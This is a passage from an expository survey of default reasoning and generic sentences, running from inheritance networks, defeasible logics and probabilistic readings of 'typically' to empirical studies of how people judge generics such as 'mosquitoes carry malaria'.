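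Preferring the shorter path makes the conclusion depend on which arrows someone drew. Suppose that Tweety is a penguin and that the network also has a redundant arrow from Tweety straight to "bird". The paths from Tweety to "flies" (through "bird") and to "does not fly" (through "penguin") are then equally long, at two steps each. Later systems therefore compare specificity. The path through "penguin" takes precedence because the network contains a path from penguins to birds. Researchers have proposed several definitions of when one path overrides another, and these can give different results in more complicated networks.

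Networks avoid lost inheritance because they treat each property separately. But they also chain the arrows from dropouts to adults and from adults to employment, which leads to the conclusion that dropouts are typically employed. Basic networks have arrows only between single classes, so they can't represent that Boris is either Swedish or Japanese, or use that fact to work out the colour of his hair.

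*Defeasible logics*, which began with the work of Donald Nute, usually leave the priorities to the designer. In a typical version, a conclusion stands if some applicable rule supports it and every applicable rule against it has lower priority than some applicable supporting rule. If the designer ranks "penguins don't fly" above "birds fly", it follows that penguins don't fly. Penguins still have wings, because no rule opposes "birds have wings". These logics can also contain *defeaters*, which block a conclusion without supporting its opposite. "Dropouts might not be employed" is a defeater, so no conclusion follows about whether John has a job, which is the result Reiter and Criscuolo wanted.

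Hand-made priorities can also represent reasons other than specificity for preferring one rule to another. For example, a recent law may override an older one, and comparing their restrictors would not reveal this. But the designer has to notice every conflict. If the designer forgets to rank the two rules about flight, we can conclude neither that penguins fly nor that they don't, though this at least avoids a wrong conclusion. Rational closure seems better for a large collection of defaults in which specificity settles most conflicts, and hand-made priorities for a small set of rules whose writers know which should prevail.

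### An impossibility result for the typicality operator

Rational closure applies to defaults of the form A ⇒ B. It is less clear what should follow from a knowledge base in Propositional Typicality Logic, where the operator • allows other kinds of statement. Booth and colleagues list ten postulates that seem reasonable and prove that these six can't all hold:

- *Inclusion*: every statement in the knowledge base follows from it.
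- *Cumulativity*: adding a statement that already follows does not change what follows.
- *Ampliativeness*: a statement follows if it is true in every ranking of situations that fits the knowledge base.
- *Conditional rationality*: the generalisations that follow obey the six rules and rational monotonicity.
- *Strict entailment*: a statement without • follows *only* if it is true in every ranking that fits.
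- *Typical entailment*: a statement about what holds in the most normal situations of all follows only if it is true in every ranking that fits.

Their proof uses two abstract statements, which we can illustrate with a smoke alarm:

1. In the most normal situations, there is no fire.
2. The most normal situations with a fire are all among the most normal situations in which the alarm rings.

Under typical entailment, it does not follow that the alarm is normally silent, because both statements are true in a ranking where fires are impossible and the alarm rings in some of the most normal situations. Since there is normally no fire, rational monotonicity then implies that there is normally no fire when the alarm rings. But by statement 2, the most normal fires are among the most normal situations in which the alarm rings, and those contain no fire. Both can hold only if fires are impossible,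 so "there is no fire" follows as a strict truth. This violates strict entailment, because the two statements also fit a ranking in which fires do occur.

Booth and colleagues offer three definitions of what follows, each of which gives up at least one postulate:

| Definition | Rankings used | What it gives up | Result for the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-entailment | the one with as many situations as possible at rank 0, then at rank 1, and so on | strict entailment | fires are impossible |
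| PT-entailment | all those in which no situation could be more normal unless another became less normal | conditional rationality | fires are possible; the alarm may or may not be normally silent |
| PT′-entailment | the PT rankings that exclude as few situations as possible | conditional rationality and typical entailment | fires are possible; the alarm is normally silent |

LM-entailment, PT-entailment and PT′-entailment all agree with rational closure if the knowledge base contains only ordinary defaults. For other knowledge bases, Booth and colleagues think the choice between LM-entailment and PT-entailment should depend on the context. They set PT′-entailment aside because it satisfies fewer of the postulates.

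The smoke alarm example suggests that this is too hasty, since PT′-entailment gives the most natural answer there. If fires are possible but abnormal, and the most normal fires are among the most normal occasions for the alarm to ring, then ringing must be abnormal too, so the alarm is normally silent in every ranking that allows fires. Typical entailment blocks this conclusion only by giving equal weight to rankings in which fires are impossible, which few people who install a smoke alarm have in mind.

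## Typically as a high proportion of cases

If "typically" means "in at least 80% of cases", it breaks the And rule, one of Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor's six rules. In a flock of 100 birds where 85 fly and 85 build nests, as few as 70 may do both.

The reason is that exceptions add up. If each of *k* properties is missing in at most a share *e* of cases, then at least a share 1 − *ke* of cases have every property. With 15% exceptions to each property, at least 40% of the birds have all four of any four properties, but there may be no birds with all seven of any seven. If the seven properties are independent, about 32% of the birds have them all.

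### The lottery paradox

A higher threshold does not help, as the philosopher Henry Kyburg's *lottery paradox* of 1961 shows. A fair lottery has 100 tickets and exactly one winner. If each possible draw is a case, ticket 1 loses in 99% of cases, so it typically loses. So does every other ticket. By the And rule, all 100 tickets typically lose, but one ticket always wins. If we raise the threshold to 99.9%, a lottery with 1,000 tickets creates the same contradiction. Only a threshold of 100% avoids this, and then "typically" means "always".

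Like the And rule, cautious monotonicity and the Or rule can fail. Friedman and Halpern's *Plausibility Measures and Default Reasoning* gives an example with a threshold of just over half, which we can apply to birds. Suppose 40 birds fly but don't build nests, 20 do both, and 40 build nests but don't fly. Most of the birds fly and most build nests, but only 20 in 100 do both, so the And rule fails. Cautious monotonicity fails because only 20 of the 60 nest-builders fly. The Or rule failed in the example of the firm whose French and German speakers typically work abroad. Reflexivity, left logical equivalence and right weakening hold at any threshold.

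One response to the paradox is to give up the And rule. Another is to refuse to conclude that any particular ticket will lose. Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, find the second response unsatisfactory, because people who buy a ticket should plan their lives assuming that they won't win.

### Keeping count of the exceptions

Someone who gives up the And rule can still combine conclusions by counting the exceptions. In 1992 Wiebe van der Hoek and John-Jules Meyer did this for knowledge with *graded modalities*, operators that count situations. Ma and van Ditmarsch's *Dynamic Graded Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates the idea with an agent who has three sources of information. All three support p, but only two support q. Ordinary epistemic logic can express that the agent knows p and doesn't know whether q, but not that she is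 more confident in q than in its denial.

Let K<sup>n</sup>φ mean that φ is false in at most *n* of the situations the agent considers possible. K<sup>0</sup> is then the ordinary knowledge operator. If each source corresponds to one situation, K<sup>0</sup>p and K<sup>1</sup>q are true. The denial of q has two exceptions, so she can accept it only at grade 2. The allowances add when we combine conclusions:

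If K<sup>n</sup>φ and K<sup>m</sup>ψ, then K<sup>n+m</sup>(φ ∧ ψ).

If φ has at most *n* exceptions and ψ has at most *m*, then "φ and ψ" has at most *n* + *m*, because any situation in which it is false is an exception to φ or to ψ. In the lottery, an agent who considers 100 draws possible accepts "ticket 1 loses" with one exception, "tickets 1 to 10 all lose" with ten, and "all the tickets lose" with 100. Those 100 exceptions cover every situation she considers possible, so accepting the last statement rules nothing out and there is no paradox.

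Only K<sup>0</sup> can be knowledge in the strict sense, because at any higher grade the actual situation may be one of the exceptions. Counting exceptions can also be awkward. When Zoe knows only that exactly 85 of the 100 birds fly, about 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> situations are compatible with her information. Tweety is flightless in 15% of them, so she can accept that Tweety flies only if she allows about 3.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> exceptions. If she also starts to wonder whether it is raining, both numbers double although she is no less confident about Tweety, so the proportion of exceptions would be a more stable measure than the count.

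### Truth in a sufficiently large set of situations

Van Ditmarsch and Kuijer, in *Knowledge Without Complete Certainty*, reject both counts and shares, partly because of the lottery paradox. In their logic, an agent knows φ if φ is true in a *sufficiently large* set of the situations she considers possible. The designer of the model decides which sets are large, subject to these conditions:

- At least one set is large, and the empty set is not.
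- Any set that contains a large set is large.
- The situations that two large sets have in common also form a large set.

Mathematicians call such a collection of sets a *filter*. The last condition guarantees the And rule, because if φ is true throughout one large set and ψ throughout another, both are true throughout the overlap, which is also large. The sets containing at least 80% of situations do not form a filter, because two of them may have only 60% of situations in common.

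Van Ditmarsch and Kuijer's clearest example involves infinitely many situations. Someone draws a number at random from the interval between 0 and 1. If we count a set as large when its probability is 1, the numbers that are not fractions form a large set, because the fractions have a total probability of zero. An agent then knows that the number will not be a fraction, even if it turns out to be a fraction.

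If there are finitely many situations, those common to all the large sets form a core that is itself large, and a set is large exactly when it contains the whole core. The number of situations in a set therefore matters less than the word "large" suggests. Knowing φ means having considered every situation in the core and found φ true in all of them. This resembles the normality reading, with relevant situations in place of the most normal ones.

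In another of their examples, a software engineer called Claire tells a client that she knows her program will finish and return "TRUE". A power cut would stop it, but she and the client take for granted that there will be none, so the core contains only uninterrupted runs. Claire therefore knows that the program will finish, even if the power is about to fail. She does not know this if she has overlooked some of the uninterrupted runs, even if the program would return "TRUE" in those runs too.

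This has a drawback in the finite lottery. Claire can know that ticket 1 will lose only if the core excludes the draw in which it wins. The core can't exclude all 100 draws, since it would then be empty, and in a fair lottery there is no reason to exclude one rather than another. The natural choice is to include them all, but then she doesn't know that any particular ticket will lose.

### Proportions arbitrarily close to 100%

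Ernest Adams, and later Judea Pearl, kept the And rule by replacing the fixed threshold with a limit. A ⇒ B is true for an infinite sequence of probability assignments if the probability of B given A tends to 1 along the sequence, or if A has probability zero. A generalisation follows from others if it is true for every sequence for which the others are all true.

Exceptions still add up, but this no longer matters. Suppose that a share ε of birds don't fly and a share ε don't build nests. At most 2ε fail to do both, and 2ε shrinks to zero when ε does. Similar bounds restore the other two rules:

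| Rule | Exceptions to each premise | Most exceptions to the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| And | ε | 2ε |
| Or | ε | 2ε |
| Cautious monotonicity | ε | ε / (1 − ε) |

These bounds are useful even for someone who prefers a threshold. If the premises hold in at least 90% of cases, a single use of any of the three rules gives a conclusion that holds in at least 80%. To guarantee the same 80% after a longer chain of reasoning, the premises must hold in a higher proportion of cases.

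In a lottery with 100 tickets, the chances of winning add up to 1, so they can't all approach zero. On this definition, the 100 statements "ticket 1 typically loses", "ticket 2 typically loses" and so on therefore can't all be true. That avoids the contradiction, but it also means that a 99% chance of losing isn't enough for "typically". Similarly, in a flock of 100 birds, the highest proportion below 100% is 99%, which isn't arbitrarily close to 100%, so "birds typically fly" would be true of the flock only if all the birds flew. The definition seems better suited to an idealised population than to a real one.

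The high-proportion reading of "typically" also doesn't let us infer "white birds typically fly" from "birds typically fly", because white birds could be among the vanishingly small share of birds that don't fly.

### Why so many definitions give the same rules

Adams's limits and Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor's normality orderings have little in common, yet the same generalisations follow from any given set under both definitions. Pearl thought this remarkable. Two other approaches, one ranking situations by how possible they are and the other by how surprising they are, lead to the same six rules. Friedman and Halpern argue that this agreement was almost inevitable.

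A *plausibility measure* assigns each set of situations a degree of plausibility. The degrees need not be numbers, and some may not be comparable with each other. The main requirement is that a set is at least as plausible as any of its subsets. Under this approach, A ⇒ B is true if A is impossible or if "A and B" is more plausible than "A and not B".

Ordinary probability is one such measure. With it, A ⇒ B means that B holds in more than half of the A-cases, so the And rule fails. Friedman and Halpern looked for the condition that would restore it. Let X, Y and Z be sets of situations that don't overlap:

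If X ∪ Y is more plausible than Z, and X ∪ Z is more plausible than Y, then X is more plausible than Y ∪ Z.

In their example as applied to birds, X is the 20 birds that both fly and build nests, Y is the 40 that only fly, and Z is the 40 that only build nests. X and Y together outnumber Z by 60 to 40, and X and Z together outnumber Y by the same margin. But Y and Z together outnumber X by 80 to 20, so the condition fails. The condition implies that if X is more plausible than Y and more plausible than Z, it is also more plausible than the two combined, so less plausible alternatives can't outweigh a more plausible one by number, as they can when birds are counted.

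Friedman and Halpern prove that all six rules hold for a measure if and only if it satisfies this condition and the union of any two impossible sets is also impossible. All the approaches mentioned above meet both requirements. They are also *rich*, meaning that for any list of mutually exclusive statements, some measure ranks them in the listed order, with the last one impossible. Richness ensures that the only conclusions that follow are those derivable from the six rules.

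So a new definition of "typically" is unlikely to let us draw more conclusions if those conclusions must still hold in *every* suitable measure. To conclude that white birds fly, we have to select particular measures, as rational closure does.

### From proportions to degrees of belief

The *random-worlds method* of Bacchus and colleagues makes such a selection by treating all possible situations as equally likely. It reads "birds typically fly" as "approximately 100% of birds fly", which they write as:

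‖Fly(x) | Bird(x)‖<sub>x</sub> ≈ 1

The expression between the double bars is the share of birds that fly, and the subscript shows which variable we are counting over. Other shares work in the same way, so one knowledge base can contain defaults, statistics and strict rules. The method then assigns a degree of belief to any statement:

1. Choose a number of individuals, N, and list every situation with that many individuals.
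2. Discard the situations that conflict with the knowledge base.
3. Find the share of the remaining situations in which the statement is true.
4. See what this share approaches as N grows without limit and then as the margin of error in "approximately" shrinks to zero.

If this limit exists, it is the degree of belief, and a statement with a degree of belief of 1 is a default conclusion. We know N for Zoe's flock, so we need only the first three steps. Tweety flies in 85% of the situations compatible with what Zoe knows, so Zoe's degree of belief that Tweety flies is 0.85. The 85% statement in the knowledge base is about birds and is true or false in each situation, whereas the 0.85 is a property of the whole set of situations.

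The method can ignore irrelevant information. In the great majority of ways to colour a large flock, the proportion of white birds is almost the same among the flyers as among the others. Learning that Tweety is white therefore leaves the degree of belief that it flies at 0.85. The share of birds that fly could not justify this step without the equal weights.

Specificity also holds, so if birds typically fly and penguins typically don't, the degree of belief that a penguin flies is 0. Penguins still inherit unrelated properties of birds, such as warm blood, which they would not do under rational closure.

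For the Nixon diamond, suppose that a share α of Quakers and a share β of Republicans are pacifists, and that very few people are both. Bacchus and colleagues prove that the degree of belief that Nixon is a pacifist is:

αβ / (αβ + (1 − α)(1 − β))

If 80% of Quakers and 20% of Republicans are pacifists, the degree of belief that a Quaker Republican is a pacifist is 0.5. If the share is 80% in both groups, it is about 0.94, because two separate pieces of evidence point the same way. If Quakers typically are pacifists and Republicans typically aren't, meaning approximately all Quakers and approximately no Republicans are, the result depends on which approximation is closer to exact. The designer therefore has to say which default is stronger. If they are equally strong, the degree of belief is 0.5.

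In a lottery with 100 tickets, the degree of belief that a given ticket wins is 0.01, and the degree of belief that some ticket wins is 1. If we know only that the number of tickets is large, we conclude by default that any particular ticket loses, and also that some ticket wins. The And rule holds for default conclusions, but it combines only finitely many at a time, so we cannot use it to conclude that every ticket loses.

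### People who normally go to bed late

Because a share can appear inside another share, the language can express generalisations about people whom we describe by their habits. Bacchus and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Michael Morreau:

Typically, people who normally go to bed late normally rise late.

Reiter's default logic can't express this sentence, because the sentence uses one default to pick out the people to whom another applies. In the random-worlds language, we can build it from the inside:

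1. A person x normally goes to bed late if x does so on almost all days: ‖BedLate(x, y) | Day(y)‖<sub>y</sub> ≈ 1. Call such people *night owls*.
2. A person x normally rises late if x does so on almost all days: ‖RiseLate(x, y) | Day(y)‖<sub>y</sub> ≈ 1. Call such people *late risers*.
3. Almost all night owls are late risers: ‖LateRiser(x) | NightOwl(x)‖<sub>x</sub> ≈ 1.

In the first two steps the cases are days, and in the third they are people. Suppose we know only that Alice normally goes to bed late. She is then a night owl, so we conclude with degree of belief 1 that she is a late riser, meaning that she rises late on almost all days. Cautious monotonicity and Cut let us add this conclusion to the knowledge base without changing what follows from it. Since tomorrow is a day, we also conclude with degree of belief 1 that she will rise late tomorrow.

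In "Typically, people who go to bed late rise late the next morning", each case instead pairs a person with a day on which that person goes to bed late. Someone who usually goes to bed early, but stays up late once and rises at dawn the next morning, is an exception to this claim but not to the one about night owls.

Counting pairs also helps with another of their examples, in which elephants typically like zookeepers but typically don't like Fred, who is a zookeeper. A default rule for all elephants and zookeepers would also apply to Fred and conflict with the rule about him, unless the designer made him an exception. If we count pairs of elephants and zookeepers, both generalisations can be true, because the pairs that include Fred are a negligible share when there are many zookeepers.

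### What equal weights assume

The equal weights can have odd effects. Suppose that 15% of people with high cholesterol and 9% of heavy smokers develop heart disease, and that Fred belongs to both groups. Bacchus and colleagues use this example against Kyburg's earlier method, which relies on a single best class of people to compare Fred with. No class qualifies here, so the method leaves his risk anywhere between 0 and 1. They think some combination of the two figures would be more useful.

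But if these figures are all we have, random worlds puts Fred's risk below 9%. When nothing is known about a property, the method assumes that about half of all individuals have it. Both figures are far below half, so each counts as evidence against heart disease. They note the same effect for a Republican banker when 20% of bankers and 20% of Republicans are pacifists, and regard it as reasonable, but it is much less reasonable for Fred. Adding the rate of heart disease in the general population should correct this, but the designer has to notice that it is missing.

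The result can also depend on the vocabulary. If "white" is the only predicate and we know nothing, the degree of belief that an object is white is 1/2. If we divide "not white" into "red" and "blue", it falls to 1/3. Bacchus and colleagues report a proof by Halpern and Koller that essentially every interesting method of drawing uncertain conclusions has this problem to some degree.

A more practical weakness of random worlds is that it gives no straightforward way to learn from samples. If 90% of the birds in a sample fly, the degree of belief that a bird outside the sample flies is still 1/2. Someone has to decide that the sample is representative and enter 90% as the proportion of all birds that fly.

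### Lining up "most", "usually" and "likely"

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, studied vague words for quantity, for how usual something is and for likelihood. Schwartz, in *A Logic for Qualified Syllogisms*, puts them on a common scale and suggests numerical limits for each level:

| Quantity | Usuality | Likelihood | Share or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | always | certainly | exactly 1 |
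| most | usually | likely | from 2/3 to just below 1 |
| many, about half | frequently, often | uncertain, about 50-50 | between 1/3 and 2/3 |
| few, some | occasionally, seldom | unlikely | above 0, up to 1/3 |
| no | never | certainly not | exactly 0 |

The scale lets us argue from one column to another. If most birds can fly and Tweety is a bird, it is likely that Tweety can fly. "Usually, if something is a bird, it can fly" gives the same conclusion. Random sampling links the columns, because if most birds in a population can fly, one picked at random probably can too.

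Schwartz adds rules for combining likelihoods from different lines of reasoning. "Likely" and "unlikely" combine to "uncertain", so if most Quakers are pacifists and most Republicans aren't, it is uncertain whether Nixon, who was both, is a pacifist. Two "likely" lines still give only "likely", whereas random worlds would raise the degree of belief. More specific information takes priority, so a penguin doesn't inherit "likely to fly" from birds.

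The levels don't overlap, so "usually" excludes "always" and "some" excludes "most". People may imply these exclusions when they choose the weaker word, but in logic "birds sometimes fly" is true even if all birds do.

The columns are also not always interchangeable. Schwartz says that usuality expresses past experience with a population, quantity expresses its current state, and likelihood expresses what we expect. After the storm that left only 25 of the 100 birds able to fly, past experience may still make it true that birds in this flock *usually* fly, but *most* of them can't. The likelihood that a given bird will fly tomorrow should be based on the flock's current state.

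### The case for a plain threshold

Kyburg and Teng, in *Evaluating Defaults*, defend fixed thresholds despite the lottery paradox. They complain that designers adopt default rules because the rules look right and then adjust them until the conclusions look right too. They propose an independent test of a default rule's quality, based on how often the rule leads to error.

The test requires an error tolerance, such as 15%, which plays the same role as a significance level in statistics. A default rule is valid at that tolerance if, whenever it applies, its conclusion is false in at most 15% of the situations that fit the evidence and background knowledge. If we know that between 85% and 95% of birds fly, the rule that birds typically fly is valid at 15%. Kyburg and Teng object that Adams, Pearl, and Bacchus and colleagues rely on things well beyond what an empirical researcher can know, such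 as every possible probability assignment or the limit of an endless series.

A designer can also use statistics to decide when a rule needs an exception. Suppose we have seen few red birds and know only that between 50% and 100% of them fly. This range includes the whole range for birds in general, so we have no reason to treat red birds differently, and the rule still applies to them. If we learn that between 50% and 70% of red birds fly, the rule must exclude birds that we know to be red.

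Like Reiter, Kyburg and Teng want the conclusion to be "Tweety flies" rather than "Tweety probably flies", so that we can use it as a premise in further reasoning. That brings back the lottery paradox. They discuss a version in which each species makes up a small share of all birds, so for any given species we can conclude that Tweety doesn't belong to it. In default logic, we can keep applying these rules until one species is left, and then conclude that Tweety belongs to that species without any evidence that it does.

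Their remedy is *sequential thresholding*. After drawing a conclusion, we discard the situations in which it is false and test the next rule against those that remain. In a lottery with 100 tickets and a tolerance of 3%, the risk of error in concluding that a ticket will lose is 1 in 100 for the first ticket and 1 in 99 for the second. We can go on until 33 tickets are left, when the risk first exceeds 3%.

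By then we have concluded that 67 particular tickets will lose. Each step was within the tolerance, but the chance that all 67 conclusions are true is only 33%. The order in which we consider the tickets also affects which 67 we rule out. It would be safer to test all the conclusions together against the original set of situations. The graded operators do this by adding up the exceptions, which would let us rule out only three tickets.

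Bacchus and colleagues had already considered a threshold below 100% in their 1996 paper, while discussing a similar puzzle about bird species. They think it gives up too much, because default conclusions would no longer have a degree of belief of 1 or obey all six rules. They also think a definition should sometimes reject a set of defaults. If a finite list of species covers all birds, the species can't each make up a negligible share, so in their view someone who calls every species exceptional has made a mistake. They mention a compromise in which "almost all" means "arbitrarily close to 100%" when that is consistent, and otherwise allows just enough exceptions to restore consistency.

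## How human judgments of generalisations test the formal readings

People often accept generics about minorities and reject generics about majorities, which is evidence against reading "birds fly" as "a high proportion of birds fly". Most English speakers accept "ducks lay eggs", although only adult females lay them, and "mosquitoes carry malaria", although very few mosquitoes do. They reject "Canadians are right-handed", although most Canadians are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* points out that people who accept "ducks lay eggs" reject "ducks are female", even though every duck that lays eggs is female, so at least as many ducks are female as lay eggs.

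Adding "typically" to these sentences changes the judgments:

| Generic | Share with the property | Without "typically" | With "typically" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ducks lay eggs | under half | true | doubtful, unless it is about how ducks reproduce |
| Mosquitoes carry malaria | very few | true | false |
| Canadians are right-handed | most | false | true |
| Books are paperbacks | most | false | true |

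The last column rests on intuition rather than an experiment, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same observation about "generally", "usually" and "often". Adding any of these words to "books are paperbacks" makes it true. So a bare generic doesn't mean the same as its version with "typically". The sentences about mosquitoes and Canadians therefore don't count against reading "typically" as a high proportion, since their versions with "typically" follow the proportions quite well.

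People accept "mosquitoes carry malaria" even though most mosquitoes don't carry it, so generics are not interchangeable with "typically" statements, although logicians often treat "birds fly" and "birds typically fly" as equivalent. A program that collected generics from text and stored each one as a default would wrongly conclude that any given mosquito carries malaria.

### Prevalence and cue validity

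*Prevalence* is the share of a kind's members that have a property. *Cue validity* is how strongly the property indicates that something belongs to the kind. Few mosquitoes carry malaria, so the property has low prevalence, but its cue validity is high because an insect that carries malaria is almost certainly a mosquito. Most Canadians are right-handed, but right-handedness has low cue validity for being Canadian because most right-handed people are from other countries.

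Ryu, Yang and Park (2022), in *Flexible Acceptance Condition of Generics from a Probabilistic Viewpoint*, measured how prevalence and cue validity affect people's judgments of 84 generics. They had 360 participants rate how acceptable the sentences were, from −3 to +3, and name the wider category they had used for comparison. Another 96 rated either prevalence or cue validity. For "ducks lay eggs", those rating prevalence imagined meeting a duck and said how likely it was to lay eggs, from 0 to 100. Those rating cue validity said how likely a bird that lays eggs was to be a duck, from −3 to +3.

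The wider category mentioned in the question affects cue validity. "Dolls wear dresses" had a cue validity of 2.00 when the question was about a toy in a dress, but only 0.47 in an earlier study that didn't mention toys.

Twenty of the sentences place one kind inside another, such as "dogs are mammals", and their acceptability mostly followed prevalence. For the 64 sentences that describe a feature, Ryu and colleagues fitted this equation, where A is acceptability, P is prevalence and C is cue validity:

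A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01PC

Because of the last term, prevalence matters less when cue validity is high. Ten more points of prevalence raise acceptability by 0.4 when C is 0, but by only 0.2 when C is 2.

Here are two illustrations, with the participants' average ratings as inputs:

- *Mosquitoes carry malaria.* P is 23.61 and C is 2.26, so A = −1.81 + 0.94 + 2.62 − 0.53 = 1.22. The equation correctly predicts that people accept the sentence, though their actual rating was higher, at 2.26.
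- *Canadians are right-handed.* P is 72.22 and C is −0.29, so A = −1.81 + 2.89 − 0.34 + 0.21 = 0.95. The equation predicts that people accept this sentence too, but their actual rating was −0.87.

The published coefficients are rounded, so these results are approximate. But rounding can't explain the mistake about Canadians, because it could change that result by at most about half a point.

The equation has similar trouble with "teachers are female", "engineers are male" and "humans are over 3 years old", which participants rejected even though they put the prevalence of each above 60%. Ryu and colleagues suggest that people easily think of counterexamples to sentences about human beings, and that they may not want to endorse stereotypes. The second explanation seems plausible for the sentence about engineers but not for the one about age, which is hardly a stereotype. Abassy, Feng and colleagues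 refitted the equation to the published averages in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) and got the same coefficients. They report that prevalence and cue validity explain 55% of the variance in people's ratings of the 64 sentences, leaving 45% unexplained.

The prevalence ratings used as inputs are also less reliable than they look. Participants thought that a mosquito had a 24% chance of carrying malaria, which is far too high, and that a duck was more likely to lay eggs (70%) than to be female (52%). Ryu and colleagues deliberately asked about expectations instead of facts, because they think experience shapes these judgments. For example, most pictures of lions show a mane. But people may also expect a duck to lay eggs because they already accept that ducks lay eggs. In that case, the ratings would partly reflect acceptance of the generic instead of explaining it.

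Cue validity is hard to measure too. *The Language of Generalization* (2016) compares asking participants directly for a likelihood, as Ryu and colleagues did, with naming a property and letting them list the kinds that come to mind. Only the second method met all three of the paper's conditions for a valid measure. One of Ryu and colleagues' averages supports this criticism. An egg-laying bird scored 0.54 for being a duck, on the "likely" side of the scale, although most egg-laying birds are not ducks.

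### Counting only the relevant members

Cohen (1997), in *Default Reasoning and Generics*, proposes that a default rule is adequate for a knowledge base if and only if the corresponding generic is true. Checking for contradictions would not exclude every bad rule. If a program knows that only humans drive trucks and that no bird is human, the bad rule that birds drive trucks would never cause a contradiction, because those facts would always block it. To apply his test, Cohen needs to say when a generic is true.

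His answer is that we compare a property with a set of relevant alternatives and ignore members of the kind that have none of them. Let K be the kind, F the property and Alt(F) the set of alternatives, including F itself. "Ks are F" is true if and only if:

P(F | K and at least one property in Alt(F)) > 0.5

For "ducks lay eggs", the alternatives are ways of producing offspring, such as laying eggs and giving birth to live young. Suppose that of 100 ducks, 50 are male, 10 are immature females and 40 are females that lay eggs. Only the last 40 produce offspring in any of these ways, and all of them lay eggs, so the sentence is true. For "ducks are female", the alternatives are male and female, so all 100 ducks count. Only half are female, so the sentence is false.

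A generalisation can be false even when its property is the most common alternative. By Cohen's figures, Hindi is the most common language in India but only 30% of the population speak it, so "citizens of India speak Hindi" is false.

Cohen uses probabilities instead of counting actual members because generics also cover future and possible cases. If every current Supreme Court judge happened to have an odd Social Security number, the generic "Supreme Court judges have odd Social Security numbers" would still be false.

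This condition doesn't explain "mosquitoes carry malaria". Cohen adds a second, *relative* reading, on which a generic is true if members of the kind are more likely to have the property than members of comparable kinds. Mosquitoes are more likely to carry malaria than other insects. But the relative reading doesn't support a default. "Bulgarians are good weightlifters" may be true because Bulgaria produces more good weightlifters than other countries, but Cohen agrees that we shouldn't conclude that Boris, a Bulgarian, is a good weightlifter. His test for default rules therefore works only for generics on the first reading, and a program would have to identify the reading before adding a rule.

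"Canadians are right-handed" is true on the absolute reading but false on the relative one, because Canadians are no more likely to be right-handed than anyone else. People would have reason to reject the sentence if they chose the relative reading. However, Cohen treats the absolute reading as the usual one, and it isn't clear why people would pass over it here.

Cohen also needs an extra condition for "bees are sterile", since most bees are sterile workers. He requires the probability to be high enough in every salient subdivision of the kind, and queen bees fail this test. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two objections from the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie that this condition does not answer:

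- Humans are more likely to be autistic than other mammals are, but "humans are autistic" sounds false.
- If fleas carried the West Nile virus at a higher rate than mosquitoes and vastly outnumbered all other insects, a mosquito would be less likely to carry it than the average insect. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" would still seem true, because people could still catch it from a mosquito.

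### Dangerous properties and characteristic properties

Leslie explains the mosquito sentences by classing carrying malaria or the West Nile virus as a *striking* property. She argues that people generalise from a few cases when a property is dangerous, because ignoring a real danger usually does more harm than avoiding a harmless insect. Three preregistered experiments in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences* support this. Participants were more willing to endorse a generic when the property had a high impact, especially when few members of the kind had it.

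Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?*, found a much weaker effect. They point out that familiar examples mix up two explanations, because malaria is both dangerous and more common in mosquitoes than in other insects. To separate the explanations, they showed students figures for pairs of invented alien groups and asked how far the figures justified a generic about one of the groups. About 25%, 50% or 75% of that group had the property, which was about 20% more common, equally common or about 20% less common in the other group.

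In the final sample of 175 students, prevalence in the group itself affected ratings most. The average rating, on a scale from −3 to +3, rose from −1.31 at 25% prevalence to −0.16 at 50% and 1.40 at 75%, and prevalence alone explained 66% of the variance. The comparison with the other group changed the average by only about a quarter of a point. Danger made a clear difference only at 50% prevalence, where it raised the average by 0.14.

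This is evidence against the idea that danger always makes people much more willing to generalise. It is a weaker test of the mosquito sentences, because the lowest prevalence in the experiment was about 25%, while around 1% of mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus. Students judging from a table whether a sentence is a justified conclusion may also pay more attention to numbers than people do in conversation. Hermans and colleagues say that a larger difference between the groups might have had a stronger effect.

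The mosquito sentences may instead be about what mosquitoes are disposed to do. *Generalizing About Striking Properties* discusses the view that something in the biology of mosquitoes makes them liable to carry the virus, even if they never do. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" would then be true of nearly all mosquitoes, but it would no longer support the conclusion that a given mosquito is infected.

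People also accept "ducks lay eggs", which danger doesn't explain. The psychologist Sandeep Prasada and colleagues distinguish properties that are *characteristic* of a kind, as laying eggs is part of what ducks are like, from those that are merely common in it, such as being right-handed, which has nothing to do with being Canadian even though most Canadians are. This distinction also explains why people reject "humans are over 3 years old" and accounts for several of the sentences that Ryu and colleagues' equation gets wrong.

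A property doesn't have to be characteristic for people to accept the generic, however. Prasada and colleagues class "cars have radios" as merely common, but Ryu and colleagues' participants gave it an acceptability of 2.41 and a prevalence of 91%. Perhaps a very common property is enough on its own, at least for cars. It is also difficult to measure whether a property is characteristic without indirectly asking whether the generic sounds right. (Abassy and colleagues find that language models, like people, favour characteristic properties but give little weight to striking ones.)

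### Properties that no individual combines

For Nicholas Asher and Michael Morreau, the generic "dogs have four legs" is true if and only if every dog has four legs in the situations that are most normal *for that dog*. A three-legged dog called Fido is no counterexample, because he would have had four legs if things had gone normally. If we know only that Fido is a dog, we can conclude by default that he has four legs, since we have no reason to think that anything went wrong.

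A male duck can live a perfectly normal life without laying an egg, and a mosquito can live one without carrying malaria. Asher and the philosopher Francis Jeffry Pelletier replied that "ducks lay eggs" is about a subkind, female ducks. But if speakers can restrict "ducks" to females, "ducks are female" should also be true. If they can restrict it to males, "ducks don't lay eggs" should be true.

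The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports further evidence against the reply. In one experiment, participants were no more willing to accept a generic when all members of one sex had the property than when half of all members had it regardless of sex. In another, as in a later study by Ryu and colleagues, people judged a duck more likely to lay eggs than to be female, which is hard to explain if they are thinking only of females. Asher and Pelletier revised their account in 2012 to deal with these problems. At least one study, however, has found evidence for restriction.

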